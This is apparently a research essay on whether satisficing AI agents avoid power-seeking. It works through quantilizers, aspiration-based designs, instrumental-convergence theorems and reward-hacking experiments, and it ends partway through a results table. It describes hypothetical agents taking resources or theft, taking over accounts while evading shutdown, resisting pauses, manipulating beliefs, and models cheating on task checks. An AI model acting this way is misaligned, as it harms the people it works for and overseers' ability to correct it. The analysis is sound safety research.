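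The hardest case for the sceptics is an owner who refuses to sell. Suppose that one company owns all the wire, and the agent can neither persuade it with more money nor find another material. Then only plans that take the wire against the company's wishes are good enough. An agent with Thorstad's values would give up, just as he would give up an ambition that required robbing a bank. A satisficer that cares only about paperclips has no reason to respect the refusal, so asking first would not make it safe.

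### Whether the sceptics' examples are hard enough

Defenders of the view that hard goals require resources can answer that most of the sceptics' examples are easy. People already earn salaries, find romance, buy milk and win chess games without unusual power, so we should expect that an AI could too. Even increasing Amazon's market share is possible for a large company using ordinary business methods. By contrast, Bensinger was writing about fast whole-brain emulation, and Jenner and Treutlein mention preventing all diseases. Nobody knows how to do either, so the sceptics cannot point to an ordinary method.

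The Manhattan Project is a better test. Grace mentions it to show how little difference one genius makes to a large project, but it also attempted something nobody had done before, and it took about 100,000 people several years. The United States government supplied the resources, so the scientists didn't have to seize them. This supports the sceptics, since even a very hard goal didn't lead the people pursuing it to take over their country. But the government paid for the project because it wanted the bomb, which gave it the power to destroy cities. An AI with an equally hard goal would need an equally willing sponsor, and what it produced could be dangerous even if it had permission for everything it used.

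## The view that the rule for choosing among good-enough plans matters most

A threshold determines which plans a satisficer will accept, but not which of them it will carry out. The paperclip agent would be a satisficer whether it filled an order for 5 boxes with the resources it already had or always acquired more first. Some researchers therefore focus on the rule the agent uses to choose among acceptable plans.

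### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, introduced the quantilizer in 2016. It needs a utility function, a base distribution and a fraction q, and it chooses a plan in three steps:

1. Rank the plans in the base distribution by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, keep plans until their combined base probability is q.
3. Draw one of the plans kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

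If q is 0.1, the agent draws from the best tenth of what it would ordinarily do. If q is 1, it keeps every plan and imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximizer that considers only plans the base distribution could produce.

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's results, gives the example of an AI assigned to cure cancer. The AI could lower cancer rates by making some other fatal disease more common, and a badly written utility function might rank that plan near the top. A person trying to cure cancer would almost never do this, so a quantilizer whose base distribution reflects what people do is unlikely to do it either. The same reasoning applies to seizing resources and to handing the job to a maximizer.

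We can work out how unlikely. Suppose that plans of some kind have a combined base probability of p. Those that survive step 2 have a combined base probability of at most p. Step 3 divides every surviving probability by q so that they add up to 1. Therefore

P(the quantilizer picks a plan of this kind) ≤ p/q

So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes any kind of plan at most ten times as common as it ordinarily is. Average costs also rise at most tenfold, as long as no plan has a negative cost. If a person's ordinary plans cause an average of $2 of unforeseen damage, this quantilizer's plans cause an average of at most $20. Nobody has to list the damaging plans in advance, which is the main attraction of the method.

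Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee of this type. A commenter on the forum post *Explained simply* considers that theorem the important part of her work, and paraphrases its condition as knowing only one thing about the true losses, that ordinary conduct keeps the expected loss within bounds. The commenter also describes drawing N plans and taking the best as a simpler method that is almost as good. If a kind of plan has base probability p, the chance that it appears among N draws is at most N × p, which is the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

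### How difficulty loosens the bound

A satisficer that picks good-enough plans in proportion to the base distribution is already a quantilizer. Its good-enough plans are the best fraction q of its ordinary plans, where q is the chance that an ordinary plan reaches the threshold. Since the difficulty of the goal is log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits,

p/q = p × 2<sup>difficulty</sup>

Each extra bit of difficulty doubles the bound. Once the difficulty reaches log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out. Plans that acquire resources make up 5% of the paperclip agent's ordinary plans, so the bound reaches 1 at log<sub>2</sub>(20), or about 4.3 bits.

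| Threshold | Chance q | Difficulty in bits | Upper bound on acquiring | Actual acquiring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9045 | 0.1 | 6% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.5225 | 0.9 | 10% | 9% |
| 9 | 0.1405 | 2.8 | 36% | 32% |
| 9.9 | 0.05455 | 4.2 | 92% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.045 | 4.5 | none | 100% |

The bound is close to the actual share because at least 90% of the acquiring plans reach each of these thresholds. The bound fails at about 9.95 boxes, just before the agent runs out of plans that use only its own means.

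The bound stays useful for much harder goals when the kind of plan is rarer. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million involves disabling the office's security cameras. When the order is for 10 boxes, the chance that the agent picks such a plan is at most 0.000001/0.045, or about one in 45,000. The bound for these plans stops being informative only at about 20 bits of difficulty. So a quantilizer can be certain to acquire resources and still be very unlikely to acquire them in a way that people almost never do. This protection seems valuable for moderately hard goals, since a new roll of wire is much less worrying than a disabled camera. It may give no protection for goals like Bensinger's brain emulation, where perhaps far fewer than one ordinary plan in a million would work.

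Designers could instead fix q and let the threshold vary. Suppose q is 0.1 for every order and the agent still ranks plans by the number of boxes they make. It then draws from the plans that make at least 9.4 boxes, and it acquires resources 45% of the time. The agent chooses the same way for every order, so it fills bigger orders less often. It fills an order for 9 boxes every time, an order for 10 boxes 45% of the time, and an order for 50 boxes 25% of the time.

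When a goal is hard, designers therefore have to choose between reliable success and a strong safety guarantee. An agent with a fixed threshold still does the job but has a weaker guarantee, while one with a fixed q keeps the same guarantee but fails more often. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very low expected utility, and this tradeoff is presumably part of the reason. Quantilizers also have trouble when they make many choices in a row, because the guarantee covers only one choice.

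### Carey's experiments with games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and video games. An agent games its specification when it earns a lot of the reward its designer wrote down but does badly at what the designer wanted. In each task, Carey gave the agent a reward that differed from the real goal, along with recordings of people playing.

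| Task | Reward given to the agent | Real goal | Recordings | What a maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far to the right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Moving forward without falling | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Scoring without trapping the ball | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

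Carey ranked the recordings by the reward given to the agent and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction, which ranged from a half to a hundredth. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the reward.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers at the real goal in all three tasks, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that learned from the best hundredth of the recordings did substantially better than the imitator, but the others hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous.

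Hopper was the favourable case because people who leaned forward more also tended to play better, so ranking the recordings by lean selected good ones. Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. He points out that the networks saw only a sample of the base distribution and only approximated a true quantilizer. The small number of games may have made this worse, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four.

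These results support the idea that staying close to human behaviour prevents some extreme strategies. They are only indirect evidence about power-seeking, because none of the tasks gave the agent resources to acquire.

### Whose habits, and which hidden costs

How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. If the staff of a trading firm routinely deceive their competitors, then p is large for plans that involve deception, and a quantilizer that copies the staff will deceive too. Somebody also has to find a base distribution for tasks that nobody has tried.

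Language models learn to produce the kind of text that people write, but this may not solve the problem. In a short forum note, Carey agrees that a model like GPT-3 can be regarded as a quantilizer, but he thinks any resulting guarantee is very weak, because the relevant q is the probability that a person would write the prompt. If one human text in a billion begins with a particular prompt, a kind of text that makes up one in ten billion of all human texts could make up a tenth of those that begin that way. A prompt that asks for the work of a brilliant engineer who has solved an unsolved problem therefore selects for a rare kind of text even before anyone ranks the answers.

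The guarantee also depends on an assumption about harms that nobody has measured. Carey divides an agent's real performance into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part the designer left out. The hidden part must not be too bad on average in the demonstrations, and Taylor's guarantee also requires an upper limit on how good it can be.

That requirement matters because hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms in the average. Suppose each of the paperclip agent's acquiring plans does 100 units of hidden harm. Another 5% of its plans make less than one box but do 100 units of hidden good, perhaps by repairing a dangerous machine. On average, the agent's ordinary conduct does no hidden harm. With a threshold of 9.9, however, the agent discards all the repair plans, and 83% of the remaining plans acquire resources. Its average hidden harm rises to 83 units, even though the ordinary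 average multiplied by 1/q is still zero.

Carey proves that when hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either a maximizer or an imitator has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If both benefits and harms are unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Plans for getting ten paperclips probably have few hidden benefits. That is harder to assume of a plan to prevent all diseases, which could have enormous side effects of both kinds. A harder goal may therefore weaken the quantilizer's guarantee through these side effects as well as through q.

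### Aiming at an exact target

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig and hosted by PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam, tries to design agents without a utility function. Its agents receive an aspiration, a constraint on the results they should produce. The project's forum post *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* says the team doubts anyone can write an objective function that would be safe to maximize. It describes the work as exploratory, without clear conclusions.

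The simplest aspiration is to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. An agent whose expected number of paperclips must equal ten can't get as many as possible, whereas a satisficer that has to get at least ten still can.

An exact target doesn't by itself prevent extreme behaviour. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes a hypothetical agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could choose at random between causing an ice age and runaway warming, with the odds set so that the expected temperature is exactly right. The post therefore proposes an algorithm that lets the agent take intermediate actions and adjusts the target along the way.

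The post's example is a household robot that goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport, which has a one-in-three chance of arriving too late, or stay at home. At the market it can buy either 3 or 6 apples. The robot first works out the lowest and highest expected number of apples for each action. These are 3 and 6 if it walks, 2 and 4 if it takes public transport, and 0 if it stays at home.

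Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. Walking can't give an expected number that low, so the nearest possible target for walking is 3. For staying at home it is 0. The robot can walk with a probability of 5/6 and otherwise stay at home, because

5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 0 = 2.5

It could also take public transport, since 2.5 lies between 2 and 4. It then needs a new target for each outcome. The original target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market in time, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it arrives too late, its target is 0. The average is still 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. At the market it buys 3 apples with probability 3/4 and 6 apples with probability 1/4. The post proves that this procedure gives the correct expected value if the target is achievable and the robot's model of the world is accurate.

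Carrying the target forward also solves Sally the Satisficer's problem on the game show. Before the coin toss, she can expect 8.5 paperclips if she accepts the host's first offer and 9 if she refuses it, so her target of 9 is at the top of the range. If she wins the toss, the range becomes 9 to 10. Her target moves to the top of the new range, and she holds out for 10 without needing to turn herself into a maximizer. With an initial target of 8.75, midway between 8.5 and 9, she would accept the first offer half the time.

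*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities at once. In its example, a shopper has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. An aspiration can also limit the probabilities of events. The office could ask, for instance, for at least a 95% chance of 9 boxes of paperclips and at most a 1% chance of acquiring resources. The agent can meet both limits with a plan that uses only its own means. If the order is for 12 boxes, every successful plan acquires resources, so the chance of success can't be higher than the chance of acquiring them, and the two limits are incompatible. Because the agent has to find an achievable target before it starts, it should discover this before it has acquired anything.

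An agent that begins as a satisficer can also become more restrained under this method. If its aspiration starts as any expected result from t up to the highest possible, this range tends to shrink as the agent carries it forward, and its upper end can drop below the highest result still available. According to Dima and colleagues, the agent will then avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

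### Preferring plans that gain little power

An aspiration usually leaves the agent a choice of several actions, and the designers use this choice to make the agent safer. With one quantity to control, the agent can pick any action and, if that action would miss the target, give some probability to another that misses in the opposite direction. For example, the shopping robot might pick walking, which gives too many apples, and balance it with some chance of staying at home. Dima and colleagues' algorithm makes the probability of the freely chosen action as high as possible.

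A safety criterion can guide the choice among good-enough plans. Heitzig relied on this possibility when he objected to Turner's argument about satisficers. One criterion in the 2024 paper is disordering potential, which the paper loosely connects with power-seeking. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. Formally, it is the greatest entropy of the future that any behaviour of the agent could produce. If the agent can bring about each of N possible futures with certainty, its disordering potential is log<sub>2</sub>(N) bits.

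Counting each whole number of boxes as one outcome, the paperclip agent has 10 possible outcomes if it uses only its own means and 100 if it first acquires resources. The disordering potential is therefore 3.3 bits in one case and 6.6 in the other. Dima and colleagues make actions with worse scores exponentially less likely:

P(action) ∝ 2<sup>−β × disordering potential</sup>

Here β determines how strongly the agent avoids disorder. Suppose the agent can reach its target with or without acquiring resources, and has to choose its first move. With β = 1, the chance that it acquires resources is (1/100)/(1/100 + 1/10) = 1/11, or 9%. The chance is 91% for Turner's satisficer when every outcome is good enough. The difference arises because each additional outcome now makes a move less likely rather than more likely. With β = 2, the chance falls to 1%.

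A measure that counts futures can mislead a designer as well as a theorist. If the agent gets the notepad, on which it can write any number from 1 to 100, when it acquires nothing, then using its own means now leads to 1,000 outcomes. With β = 1, the agent would then acquire resources 91% of the time to avoid the notepad's disorder. A useful measure has to ignore differences that don't matter to anybody, and deciding which differences those are reintroduces human values. The SatisfIA team hopes to avoid this by finding generic safety criteria that are mostly unrelated to particular human values.

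Dima and colleagues advise against always choosing the action with the best safety score, since that would be another form of optimization with its own unintended consequences. They suggest combining several criteria and keeping some randomness. They also argue that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This holds only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, which becomes less certain as the goal gets harder.

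Another of their criteria is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar jobs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single choice of plan is the average of

log<sub>2</sub>(agent's probability of the plan / ordinary probability of the plan)

A satisficer that draws good-enough plans in proportion to the base distribution multiplies the probability of each by 1/q, so it departs from ordinary conduct by exactly log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits, which is the difficulty of its goal. Any other rule that always picks a good-enough plan departs at least as far. Under any such rule, an order for 5 boxes requires a departure of at least 0.9 bits, and an order for 50 requires at least 5.3.

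### Whether anyone could build such an agent

All this assumes that designers can install the rule. The SatisfIA team wants the decision algorithm to be hard-coded and separate from the agent's knowledge of the world, so that people can check its properties. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* acknowledges that this rules out agents that consist of a single large neural network, such as a transformer, so the approach can't turn an ordinary language model into a satisficer.

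The project began with learning agents. In *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, an intern supervised by Heitzig modified two standard learning algorithms to aim for a given expected reward. The results were promising when the agent only had to choose repeatedly among a few options with uncertain rewards, but weaker in more complex tasks. Many of the difficulties came from the learning algorithms rather than the aspirations, so the team switched to planning with a known model of the world.

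Dima and colleagues chose step-by-step planning partly to save computation. An agent that makes twenty decisions with ten options each has at least 10<sup>20</sup> plans, far too many to rank as a literal quantilizer would. Their method needs preparation proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. Their numerical experiments, in small random environments, measured how much computation one part of the method needs, not how safely the agents behave.

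The project also leaves unresolved Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might meet its aspiration by getting some other system to maximize. A footnote in the informal introduction suggests a rule against causing other agents to maximize, but puts it outside the project's scope for now.

### Choosing by people's power

More recent work considers the power of people as well as the agent's own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that AI systems base their decisions explicitly on how much power humans have. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes the same approach and defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. The agent softly maximizes a total of human power across people and time, so it favours actions that increase the total but does not always take the one that increases it most.

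This would discourage an agent from getting its wire by locking people out of their own factory. But both papers warn that the agent might strategically manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to be destroyed or even paused. The gap in power between the AI and individual humans could also grow. The 2026 paper argues that these effects occur only when they increase human power by the agent's measure, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. I don't find this very reassuring, because pausing the agent is one of the main ways people could correct a bad measure, and an agent with a bad measure would misjudge when to allow a pause.

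An agent like this doesn't have a modest goal either. It can nearly always increase human power a little more, so finishing an order for ten paperclips gives it no reason to stop. The 2025 paper's expectations rest on an analysis of typical situations and an experiment in a simple grid world. The paper calls for tests in large, safety-critical settings with many agents and real people. It also suggests making the system assume that it may at any time start acting randomly or even minimizing human power, which would give it a reason to make people less dependent on it.

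Designers could use a measure of human power only to choose among plans that already fill the order. The agent would then have no reason to act after filling the order, and the measure could still steer it away from plans that disempower people.

### When every good-enough plan acquires resources

The paperclip agent must acquire something to fill an order for 12 boxes, whatever rule it follows, but the rule can affect how much it acquires. Suppose the designers add a rule that makes a plan half as likely for every five extra boxes it could produce. For an order of 12 boxes, the agent will nearly always acquire only a little more, just as if it had cautious habits to begin with. The rule can't prevent a large acquisition if the order is for 50 boxes.

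A rule can also affect how the agent gets what it needs. The agent might buy a roll of wire under one plan and steal it from the office next door under another. Both plans leave it with the same wire, so they may score almost the same on a measure of its power. If people seldom steal, a quantilizer will strongly favour buying, and so will an agent that stays close to a default policy. But a quantilizer with a fixed threshold will steal, however rarely people do, if the owner refuses to sell and stealing is the only way to reach the threshold.

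At that point, only a rule that permits failure can prevent the theft. A quantilizer with a fixed q will usually fail to fill the order, because nearly all the plans it draws from will be ordinary ones that don't work. If an agent's aspiration limits the chance of theft to 1%, no plan will meet its instructions. People would then have to supply the wire themselves, relax the limit or accept fewer boxes.

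## Whether greater capability makes a given goal safer

Once people supply the extra wire, the agent no longer has to acquire anything to fill an order for 12 boxes. If agents seek power only when their goals are hard, other improvements to the agent should have the same effect, because they let it fill more orders without acquiring resources. Turner's theorems suggest the opposite, since a more capable agent can bring about more of the outcomes that require power. This is the sharpest disagreement between the two views, partly because "capability" can mean two things.

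An agent can be capable because it already has many resources, such as money, machines, permissions and know-how. It can also be capable because it plans well, which makes it easier to devise and carry out plans for acquiring resources.

### Two improvements to the paperclip agent

Suppose the paperclip agent has an order for 9 boxes. Better machines double what it can make with its own means, from 10 boxes to 20, and nothing else changes. Now 55% of its own-means plans reach the threshold, up from 10%, and those that do have a total weight of 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5225. The acquiring plans that reach it still have a weight of 0.0455, so the acquiring share falls from 32% to 8%.

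Then suppose the agent also becomes a better planner, and half of its ordinary plans acquire resources instead of 5%. The two weights become 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455, and the share rises to 62%.

| Agent | Good enough with own means | Good enough and acquiring | Difficulty in bits | Acquiring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.095 | 0.0455 | 2.8 | 32% |
| More means | 0.5225 | 0.0455 | 0.8 | 8% |
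| Better planning | 0.05 | 0.455 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Both | 0.275 | 0.455 | 0.5 | 62% |

Each improvement makes the order easier, but only the extra means make it safer. The agent with both improvements finds the order easiest, yet it is almost twice as likely as the original agent to acquire resources. Difficulty is therefore useful for comparing two goals for the same agent, but it can mislead when comparing two agents with the same goal.

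At this threshold, the original agent's acquiring plans were 9.1 times as likely to be good enough as its other plans. Doubling its means cuts that factor to about 1.7, but better planning raises the proportion of ordinary plans that acquire resources from 5% to 50%. The two effects would cancel if better planning raised that proportion to only about 22%. Extra means also have a limited benefit. However much the agent can make by itself, the share of its good-enough plans for this order that acquire resources can't fall below about 4.6% if 5% of its ordinary plans acquire resources, or below about 48% if half of them do.

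Better planning needn't favour acquisition this strongly. A good planner might also find a way to make more paperclips from the same wire. And if an agent draws its plans from a model of what a competent person would do, as some quantilizers would, improving its planning doesn't change how often that person acquires resources. Simon also suggested that some decision makers consider fewer options when satisfactory ones are easy to find. An agent like this would look in the drawer for ten paperclips and wouldn't consider raising money, even if it were good at it.

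### Competence in Minecraft

Turner gives an example in which power-seeking grows with competence. An agent plays Minecraft, a video game with a huge map, and its reward depends on where it ends up. The rewarded place can be anywhere within a million blocks of the start. An incompetent agent wanders near the start whatever the reward, but a competent one tends to tame a horse and head for the Nether, a region where each block of travel covers eight blocks on the ordinary map. Most places are far away, so the horse and the shortcut help it reach nearly all of them. Turner acknowledges that his theorems don't yet strictly cover Minecraft.

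In this example, only about one in a million possible destinations lies within a thousand blocks of the start. The agent can walk to any of those, even after it learns to ride. If the destination is 800,000 blocks away, a more capable agent may reach it where a less capable one failed, probably by getting a horse first. Greater capability therefore makes power-seeking more common among agents with randomly chosen destinations, because most of those destinations are hard to reach.

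Turner and Tadepalli give a similar example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for staying in the game's opening state and nothing for any other, any reasonable learning algorithm will teach it to stay put. If the reward comes at the end of the game instead, only a strong algorithm will teach it to stay alive and work through the whole level. But with the original reward, even a very capable agent does nothing, because its goal is so easy.

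They argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents of the time weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers. On this account, the agents' inability protected people, but only until the algorithms improved.

### What extra options are worth

We can calculate how much an agent with a given threshold gains from having more options. Suppose it has N options, and each has a utility that is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An option falls short of a threshold t with probability t. All N fall short with probability t<sup>N</sup>, so

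P(at least one option reaches t) = 1 − t<sup>N</sup>

The table shows what happens when an agent with 10 options gains power and has 100.

| Threshold t | Options needed on average, 1/(1 − t) | Chance with 10 options | Chance with 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.999 | almost 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Each option is good enough with probability 1 − t, so an agent that examines options one at a time needs to look at 1/(1 − t) of them on average to find one. At a threshold of t = 0.5 it needs two on average, and ten will almost certainly include one that is good enough. Extra options start to matter when 1/(1 − t) is comparable with or exceeds the number the agent already has. This happens at a threshold of around 0.9 for an agent with 10 options, 0.99 for one with 100, and 0.999 for one with 1,000. A satisficer that already has many options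 therefore has less use for new ones, as long as its threshold stays the same.

Going from 10 options to 100 helps most at a threshold of about 0.975, where it raises the chance of having a good-enough option by 0.70. At 0.999 it raises that chance by less than 0.09, because even 100 options are unlikely to include a good-enough one. The agent would need about 1,000 options for a 0.63 chance. Making a goal harder can therefore reduce the benefit of a small increase in power while raising the benefit of a large one.

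A maximizer always has some use for extra options. If it goes from 10 options to 100, there is a 90% chance that the best one is new, and the same is true if it goes from 100 to 1,000.

The assumption that the utilities are independent is important. Ninety more shops that sell the same paperclips hardly count as ninety more options, because if one is good enough, the rest probably are too. The calculation also ignores what the agent must give up to get new options. In practice, it might have to risk losing the old ones.

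### No reason to seek power and a reason not to

An agent with ten options and a threshold of 0.5 almost never has a reason to seek another ninety options, but that doesn't give it a reason to avoid them. The agent in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* would be equally content with a plan to make only its ten paperclips and a plan to make them and take over the factory.

A satisficer with no objection to power may still avoid drastic plans because they are too likely to fail. Suppose it needs at least a 95% chance of getting ten paperclips, and buying them from a shop works 99% of the time. It could also take control of the company's accounts first and then order whatever it liked. If the agent is clumsy, somebody usually notices and shuts it down, so this plan works only 30% of the time and isn't good enough. If the agent becomes skilled enough for the plan to work 96% of the time,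 the plan becomes good enough too. A maximizer would still go to the shop, because 99% is better than 96%, but the satisficer could choose either plan.

A more capable agent with the same goal can still buy its paperclips from the shop, but taking over the accounts now meets its threshold too. Giving it more money for paperclips would not change that. This seems to me the strongest argument that greater capability makes a satisficer more dangerous even when its goal is easy.

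What might give an agent a reason not to seek power? The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of "going rogue", by which he means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best alternative. The choice depends on several things:

- how much the AI values the power it would gain;
- how likely it is to succeed;
- how much it objects to what it would have to do along the way;
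- how bad it considers failure;
- how satisfied it would be with the alternative.

He applies the same comparison to an employee considering whether to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She might refrain because she thinks stealing is wrong, because she would probably get caught, or because she likes her job.

Planning skill weakens some of an agent's reasons not to seek power. Fear of failure matters less to an agent that rarely fails. Carlsmith argues that objections to particular methods may also matter less to an AI that could take over the world very easily in a great many ways, because it can probably find a way that its scruples allow. For example, if each route to power has an independent 99% chance of violating some scruple, an agent with 10 routes has a 10% chance of finding an acceptable one. With 100 routes the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain.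 But finding more routes doesn't help an agent that objects to the result itself, such as people losing control, because it has the same objection to every route.

Carlsmith thinks the argument for power-seeking needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence when an AI has so many easy routes to takeover. The AI would just have to see some advantage in having taken over, compared with its best alternative. A slight advantage is enough to motivate a maximizer, but not a satisficer whose ordinary plan already reaches its threshold. If the satisficer's designers gave it a rule that prefers plans with little power, it would have a reason not to take over, and that reason would be just as strong if taking over became easy.

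Planning skill can also make a deadline restrain an AI less. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into extra computers. He expects many useful tasks to be short enough that even highly competent agents would have little incentive to acquire resources on a large scale. But he notes that the time an AI needs depends on how fast it can gain and use power. An agent that could hack the computers in thirty seconds would have time to do so, though a satisficer would need them only if it couldn't finish the task without them.

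More capable agents might also have better reasons not to acquire resources. If Thorstad is right that more capable systems will learn the wrong goals less often, plans that involve acquiring resources might get less weight as planning improves, at least when those plans would harm people.

### Tarsney's account of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney examines how far we can predict power-seeking from power alone, when we know nothing about an agent's goals. His agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. It has more power at a given point when it can still bring about a wider range of lotteries over those outcomes.

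The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The distribution treats all outcomes alike and rules out only functions that give every outcome the same utility. Power is weakly convergent if, in a choice between two positions, such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney considers four ways in which one position can be more powerful than another.

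| The more powerful position | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Offers all the same lotteries and some others | Strict |
| Extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Offers all the same lotteries and some others, after relabelling outcomes | Weak |
| Extends the range in every direction, after relabelling outcomes | Strict |

Money could extend an agent's range in every direction if it made the agent better at anything it might attempt. Survival usually increases power too, since a living agent could probably get the one lottery over outcomes available to a dead agent by doing nothing. Free information also usually increases power, because the agent can always ignore it. But Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit these definitions exactly, since most actions close off some possibilities and open up others.

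Tarsney's results assume a maximizer, and only some of them apply to a satisficer. If one position offers every lottery that another does, a satisficer that can reach its threshold from the second position can also reach it from the first. The result about absolute convergence doesn't apply. Suppose the best lottery in the weaker position is worth 0.90 and the best in the stronger one is worth 0.95. A maximizer always chooses the stronger position. A satisficer has to choose it only if its threshold is above 0.90 and no higher than 0.95. It can choose either position if its threshold is lower, and neither is good enough if its threshold is higher. He also shows that a maximizer will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to extend its range in every direction. A satisficer needs to take such a risk only if it can't reach its threshold otherwise.

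### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all his random agents. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the best expected utility for two kinds of agent in each position.

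| Agent | Can rule one out | Can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants to make the one good outcome more likely. No single ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

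The difference is similar to that between an easy goal and a hard one. Nearly any normal day at the office is compatible with ten paperclips on a desk, so power can at most protect an agent with that goal against a few accidents. Hardly any ordinary future contains ten billion paperclips, so an agent with that goal needs to be able to steer events towards a rare result. A satisficer may not need protection against accidents at all. In the table, the easy-to-please agent would accept either position with a threshold of 0.9, while the hard-to-please agent, with a threshold of 0.2, has to take the position that lets it favour one outcome.

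### When near-absolute power is within reach

The problem of ranking disappears for absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no maximizer can do better than that. No agent will ever have absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in what an agent can do makes only a small change in its expected utility. So we can predict power-seeking with more confidence if we expect agents to be capable enough to have a good chance of near-absolute power. If we instead expect them to have many powerful rivals, so that seeking power is risky and means giving up other things, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting what they will do.

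He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases in which the downsides of seeking power are too great. The exception is important for modest goals, because an agent that is already 99% sure of getting its ten paperclips can gain at most one percentage point from absolute power. Even a maximizer would accept very little risk for that gain.

If a satisficer's threshold can be reached at all, absolute power is enough to reach it. When ordinary plans also reach the threshold, the satisficer has no reason to prefer near-absolute power, though an easy goal doesn't stop it from taking power. When ordinary plans fall short, near-absolute power may be the only way to reach the threshold, and a more capable agent is more likely to be able to get it. The difficulty of the goal therefore matters a great deal for a very capable satisficer.

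Tarsney, too, distinguishes power from power over other people. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping one of them proposed. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, but leaves the question of exactly when gaining power disempowers others to future work.

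### Whether the goal stays the same

So far the goal has stayed fixed while the agent improved. Simon thought people's aspirations tend to rise when they easily find satisfactory options. A satisficer's threshold doesn't rise like this, but the people who give it orders might raise it.

Suppose the office sees that its agent can now make 20 boxes with its own means, and doubles the order from 9 boxes to 18. Only a tenth of the plans that use only the agent's own means are good enough, as before the improvement. The share of good-enough plans that acquire resources is 30%, almost back to the original 32%. If half of the agent's ordinary plans now acquire resources, that share is 89%.

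## What experiments with AI systems show about difficulty

People tend to give harder tasks to more capable agents, so in everyday use it's difficult to tell whether an agent goes beyond its permitted means because of its task or because of its habits. An experiment can separate the two by giving the same agent an easier and a harder version of a task and recording how often it does so in each.

Several groups have done this with language models, but most of them measured cheating rather than resource acquisition. The models cheated by exploiting the way a task was checked to get credit for it, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that copies a leaked answer gains no money or influence. Still, if models cheat more when honest work gets harder, that is some evidence for the intuitive view, which expects agents to acquire resources for a similar reason.

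### Harder versions of the same task

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models computing jobs such as cleaning data and searching through logs. Each job had a standard version and a hard one with more data, tighter limits on time and memory, and misleading files. Both versions offered the same shortcuts. An honest solution took a median of 12 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program) in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. The table shows how often seven of the models cheated.

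| Model | Standard version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
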